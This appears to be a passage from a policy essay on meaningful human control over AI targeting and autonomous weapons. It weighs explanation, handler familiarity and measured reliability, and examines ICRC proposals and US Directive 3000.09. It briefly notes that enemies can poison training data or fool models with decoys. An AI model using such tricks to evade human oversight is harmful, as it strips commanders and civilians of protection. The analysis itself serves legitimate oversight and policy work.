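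Amoroso and Tamburrini propose varying human control by weapon and context. They think the person in control has three jobs: to catch the machine's mistakes before they harm civilians, to remain someone a court can hold responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. By default, a person would select targets unaided or choose among a program's suggestions. States could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules about what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works.

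| Situation | Least human control they might accept |
|---|---|
| Planned attack on targets that people have already chosen | Approval, to confirm that nothing has changed |
| Attack on people or crewed vehicles where there are no civilians, such as the high seas | Approval |
| Purely defensive weapon that attacks only objects, such as incoming missiles | Veto |
| Anything that states have not agreed to exempt | Unaided selection or choice |

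A weapon would need more control if it could learn, operate in a swarm, or loiter. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of Israel's Harpy, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to attack. In that time the enemy could move a radar next to a hospital. Amoroso and Tamburrini would rule out weapons that select and attack targets on their own, unless the limits on place and time are so tight that the decision can still be traced to the operator.

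Restrictions like these can work in practice. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a change to its Brimstone missile, because the version that searched for its own targets did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The modified missile let a person pick the target with a laser.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also want designers to tell operators why a machine suggests a target, but they do not make the permitted level of autonomy depend on whether the designers succeed. Their scheme could easily include that condition. If an approver could neither get usable reasons nor check the target independently, the exception for approval would no longer apply, and the default would. The default would also need to be stricter, because it lets people choose from a program's list even when they cannot judge any of the targets on it.

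### The Red Cross's call for a ban

The ICRC links explanation to autonomy most directly. In 2021 it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained." The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) repeats the call but changes the wording to cover weapons whose functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently "understood, predicted or explained."

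The change from "and" to "or" could determine whether a ban covers a weapon whose behavior testers can predict but nobody can explain. Under the 2021 wording, failing any one of the three conditions seems to be enough for a ban. Read strictly, the 2026 wording covers only weapons that fail all three, so this weapon would not be banned. The difference may just be loose drafting, but anyone writing a treaty would have to decide whether predictability is enough without explanation.

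The ICRC is concerned that someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. Its 2026 paper expressly excludes decision support systems, so the proposed ban would not apply to a program that waits for human approval. But the same concern arises if the approver accepts everything the program proposes, because what gets hit then depends on the program and its sensors, much as it would without an approval step.

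### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that a person in the loop is not enough for control, because that person may lack information or misunderstand what the system can do. It proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design or use it and to the relevant facts in the world. If children were at the target, for example, the system would detect them and change its behavior as its users' reasons require. The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

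The tracing condition requires the same person to understand the weapon and to accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. The weapon is therefore outside meaningful human control, even though nobody has acted in bad faith.

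Neither condition requires an explanation of each output. An opaque program could track the right facts, and an engineer who never sees the truck could satisfy the tracing condition. A defender of opaque systems could therefore accept both conditions.

But someone has to find out whether the program tracks the right facts, and good results can be misleading. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well by relying on snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. An explanation can expose this kind of flaw, and so can testing the classifier on pictures of huskies in snow. Engineers would use either method before fielding the program, which fits Nathan Wood's view of who needs explanations.

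### Wood's case for familiarity

Wood accepts that opaque systems are risky but doubts that explaining them to soldiers is the remedy. Wood points out that if a weapon operates without supervision, nobody reads its explanations during the mission. A list of its likely reasons written beforehand would be either too long to use or incomplete.

If a person does supervise the system, an explanation may mean little to them unless they have long experience with the system. Wood's example is his dog, Buddy, who sniffs in at least six ways. When Buddy has found food, which might be poisonous, his sniffing gets a bit faster and more frantic. Wood could tell this to a stranger, but the stranger would have to ask, "Faster and more frantic than what?" Similarly, an approver learns nothing from "the model gave unusual weight to the tubes" unless they know how much weight the model usually gives them.

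In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) turns this into a program for using opaque systems, in which soldiers become "handlers" instead of users. Handlers would join engineers during the system's training, where they would see the data and the mistakes and try to trick the system. In the field, they would decide whether to use it and could halt a strike. Afterward, they would help find the cause of any errors and have some say over retraining.

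This is a serious alternative to explanation because it gives people another basis for doubting a machine. A handler who has often seen a model fail in fog may distrust a label it produces in fog without needing an explanation. Wood adds that people trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. He allows that explanations could help handlers who already know a system well, but they could also create a false sense of security. He thinks only experiments with real teams can settle which effect is larger.

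Wood concedes that the approach has trouble with unfamiliar situations. He expects good handlers to know that a system may fail in a new environment and to be more careful there. That works if the change is visible, such as the first snow of the winter. But if a headquarters has become a clinic and its roof still looks the same, the handler sees nothing unusual on the screen and has no reason to be more careful.

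Deception is an even harder problem. Wood notes that enemies can corrupt training data or confuse a system electronically, and that networked systems, unlike dogs, can spread one error to many weapons at once. A handler could learn some of the tricks during training, but the enemy will look for others. Explanations do not solve this either, because if a plywood launcher fools the model, a faithful explanation will point to the plywood tubes. An approver needs evidence from a source the enemy has not fooled, such as a different kind of sensor.

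A combat dog works with one handler or a few, but most users of Maven Smart System cannot attend the training of its models. Each new model would also make some of their experience out of date. A command could station a few handlers where they can warn everyone else, but ordinary approvers would then rely on the handlers' advice and would need to see it beside the proposed target.

Working closely with a machine can create its own bias. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot. Someone so attached to a machine may be slow to admit that it is wrong.

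### Letting measured reliability decide

Others would choose the system that makes fewer mistakes, regardless of explanation or familiarity. If 40 of every 1,000 attacks approved with a well-explained system hit the wrong target, compared with 25 for an opaque system, insisting on explanations would lead to 15 more mistaken attacks per 1,000. The people killed in those attacks would not benefit from an approver having read a reason.

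Wood argues that if a military system works as intended under a great many conditions, people can call it capable and reliable even though it is opaque. If it also holds back whenever the target is unclear or many civilians are nearby, they might even call it ethical. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel neither fear nor anger.

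The figures of 40 and 25 would be a very strong reason to choose the opaque system if they came from the same kind of war and investigators had checked every strike. Such figures are hard to get. To show with 95 percent confidence that a program errs in at most 1 case in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent cases without an error, because a program with that error rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 3,000 right (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05).

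Even that test would provide little evidence about rare cases. If buildings that have changed from military to civilian use make up 1 case in 500, the test would include about six of them. A program that got all six right could still misjudge 39 percent of such buildings, at the same confidence level (0.61⁶ is also about 0.05). Testers can add more of these buildings to the sample, but only if they think of this kind of case beforehand.

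An average also doesn't show who the mistakes harm. If all 25 errors come from outdated records, they may affect schools and clinics, and will recur until somebody finds the cause. A good average does not relieve a commander of the legal duty to verify each target as far as feasible.

These objections also apply to explanations, which can fail in rare cases and need testing. How much explanation an approver requires should depend on the other evidence. If testers have measured a program's reliability in the place where a unit will use it, on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, an approver can rely heavily on the test record. The record is much weaker evidence when the setting is new, the enemy is trying to deceive the system, or the target is a person or a former military building, so the approver then needs more information about the particular case.

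### Does approving a target count as selecting it?

This dispute has practical consequences under US Directive 3000.09, which treats a weapon as semi-autonomous, and so exempt from senior review, if it is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. If an operator approves all 100 proposals in a test, including 20 that testers deliberately made wrong, it is hard to say that the operator is selecting targets.

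The directive's text gives considerable support to treating approval as selection. The Department of Defense defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement," and an operator who clicks "approve" identifies a target for engagement. The directive lets semi-autonomous weapons identify potential targets and cue them to operators, so its drafters expected machines to make suggestions. The definition sets no minimum for the operator's time, evidence or understanding. The weapon's category also depends on how the department intends to use it, so an operator's poor performance would not automatically change the category.

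The opposing argument relies on a condition in the same definition, that "operator control is retained over the decision to select" targets. A person who cannot tell good proposals from bad ones arguably does not control that decision. One can also argue that the program has identified the target and the operator has only released the weapon. Both inferences are reasonable, but the directive states neither.

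Even if they are right, the weapon would not clearly become autonomous. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator," and this one still needs an operator to click. It would fit neither definition. A flow chart in the directive suggests that it should go to senior review, like any proposed weapon that fits none of the exemptions. But the chart is only an aid, and the paragraph that requires the review mentions only autonomous weapons.

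A weapon whose operators approve everything arguably breaks the directive's rules on human judgment and training, whatever its category. But enforcement is weak for exempt weapons because no senior panel checks them.

Three other provisions could help close that gap:

- Acquisition guidance must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. A reviewer could ask them to attach the results of tests with operators.
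- A service can ask the department's Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group whether a particular weapon needs senior approval.
- Combatant commanders must ensure that nobody uses a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. If approval has become a reflex in the field, a commander has grounds to ask whether the exemption still applies.

None of this helps with targeting software that is not part of a weapon system, because the directive probably does not cover it.

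### When nobody has time to read reasons

A ship's crew facing an incoming missile has no time to weigh reasons, and the Department of Defense exempts some defensive weapons from senior review. A weapon that selects its own targets is exempt if an operator supervises it, it attacks only objects, not people, and it defends a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one.

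The commander who switches the weapon on is then the person who needs an explanation. The ICRC argues that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, wherever and whenever it is active. They therefore need to know what the weapon treats as a target, what else in the area could look like one, and how the weapon fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, that adds questions: whether the enemy could tamper with the software, how well the staff have been trained, and whether they could shut the weapon down immediately.

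Limits on place, time and target type make these questions answerable. Suppose a defensive battery is near an air route that carries two airliners an hour. If the battery is on all day, 48 airliners could come within range, and the commander would have to consider whether it might mistake any of them for a missile. If it is on for only half an hour after a warning, probably only one airliner will come within range, and the crew can contact it by radio. If the software also prevents the battery from firing toward the air route, the risk to airliners is even lower.

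This also answers part of Wood's objection to explanations given in advance. A weapon that can roam a city for nine hours might encounter too many things to list, but the list is much shorter for a weapon that can fire only at fast objects over open water for 30 minutes.

According to the ICRC, armed forces already limit most autonomous weapons in such ways. They typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, keep civilians out of the area, and have a person supervise almost all of them. The ICRC warns that these constraints are loosening. Limits also depend on the commander understanding them, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will master everything on Saxon's list just because a procedure requires it.

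A crew facing an incoming missile cannot choose how fast to act, but a headquarters that wants to strike 1,000 buildings in a day sets its own pace and can slow down or assign more reviewers. It therefore cannot fairly use the exception for missile defense to excuse approvals that nobody had time to consider.

### Who takes the blame

If approvers cannot really judge proposals, their main function may be to take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology, despite having had little control over what happened.

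Explanations could make this worse. Suppose an approver has four seconds to decide, and the last line of a paragraph on the screen mentions that the building may be a clinic. After the strike, the supplier can say that its software gave a warning. The log will show that the warning was on the screen, and the approver will look careless unless investigators ask how long the paragraph takes to read.

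The handlers approach raises the same worry, because it makes a handler responsible for what the AI does. Wood considers this an advantage, since there is always someone to answer for a mistake. The arrangement is fair if handlers have the powers he proposes, including the power to halt a strike. But an armed force that gave people the title and responsibility of a handler without the months of joint training would be making them a crumple zone.

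The tracing condition offers a fairer way to assign responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who flies with an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot should check beforehand that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do, but has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If the system fails in a way the pilot could not have discovered, responsibility passes back to whoever failed to do their part. Designers must not make the pilot's checks impossible or unduly difficult.

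By that standard, an approver should answer for a mistake that they had the information, time and authority to prevent. The official who certified the system for use should answer for it if test results had already shown that approvers could not catch such mistakes. This standard is also more realistic in court, since criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and an opportunity to act differently, none of which a policy can create by naming the approver as responsible.

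### What each human role presupposes

No current rule ties each human role to a particular explanation, but a program office could use a scheme like this one when deciding how much autonomy to allow.

| Human role | Explanation it presupposes | What follows if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided selection | What the software searched, and what it left out | The analyst does not rely on the search and goes back to the original sources |
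| Choice | What all the options assume, how they differ, and what would change the ranking | The operator treats the list as unranked leads and checks each one independently |
| Approval | The evidence for and against this target, and the basis of any inference that the approver cannot check another way | People select the targets, the force restricts the setting, or it forbids the use |
| Veto | What will happen, by when, and the best reason to stop it, plus a fuller briefing beforehand | The weapon waits for approval; if there is no time for that, the commander narrows its limits or keeps it off |
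| Switching on a weapon that selects its own targets | What could match its target profile in this place and period, and how it fails | The commander narrows the place, time and target types until someone can answer, or leaves the weapon off |
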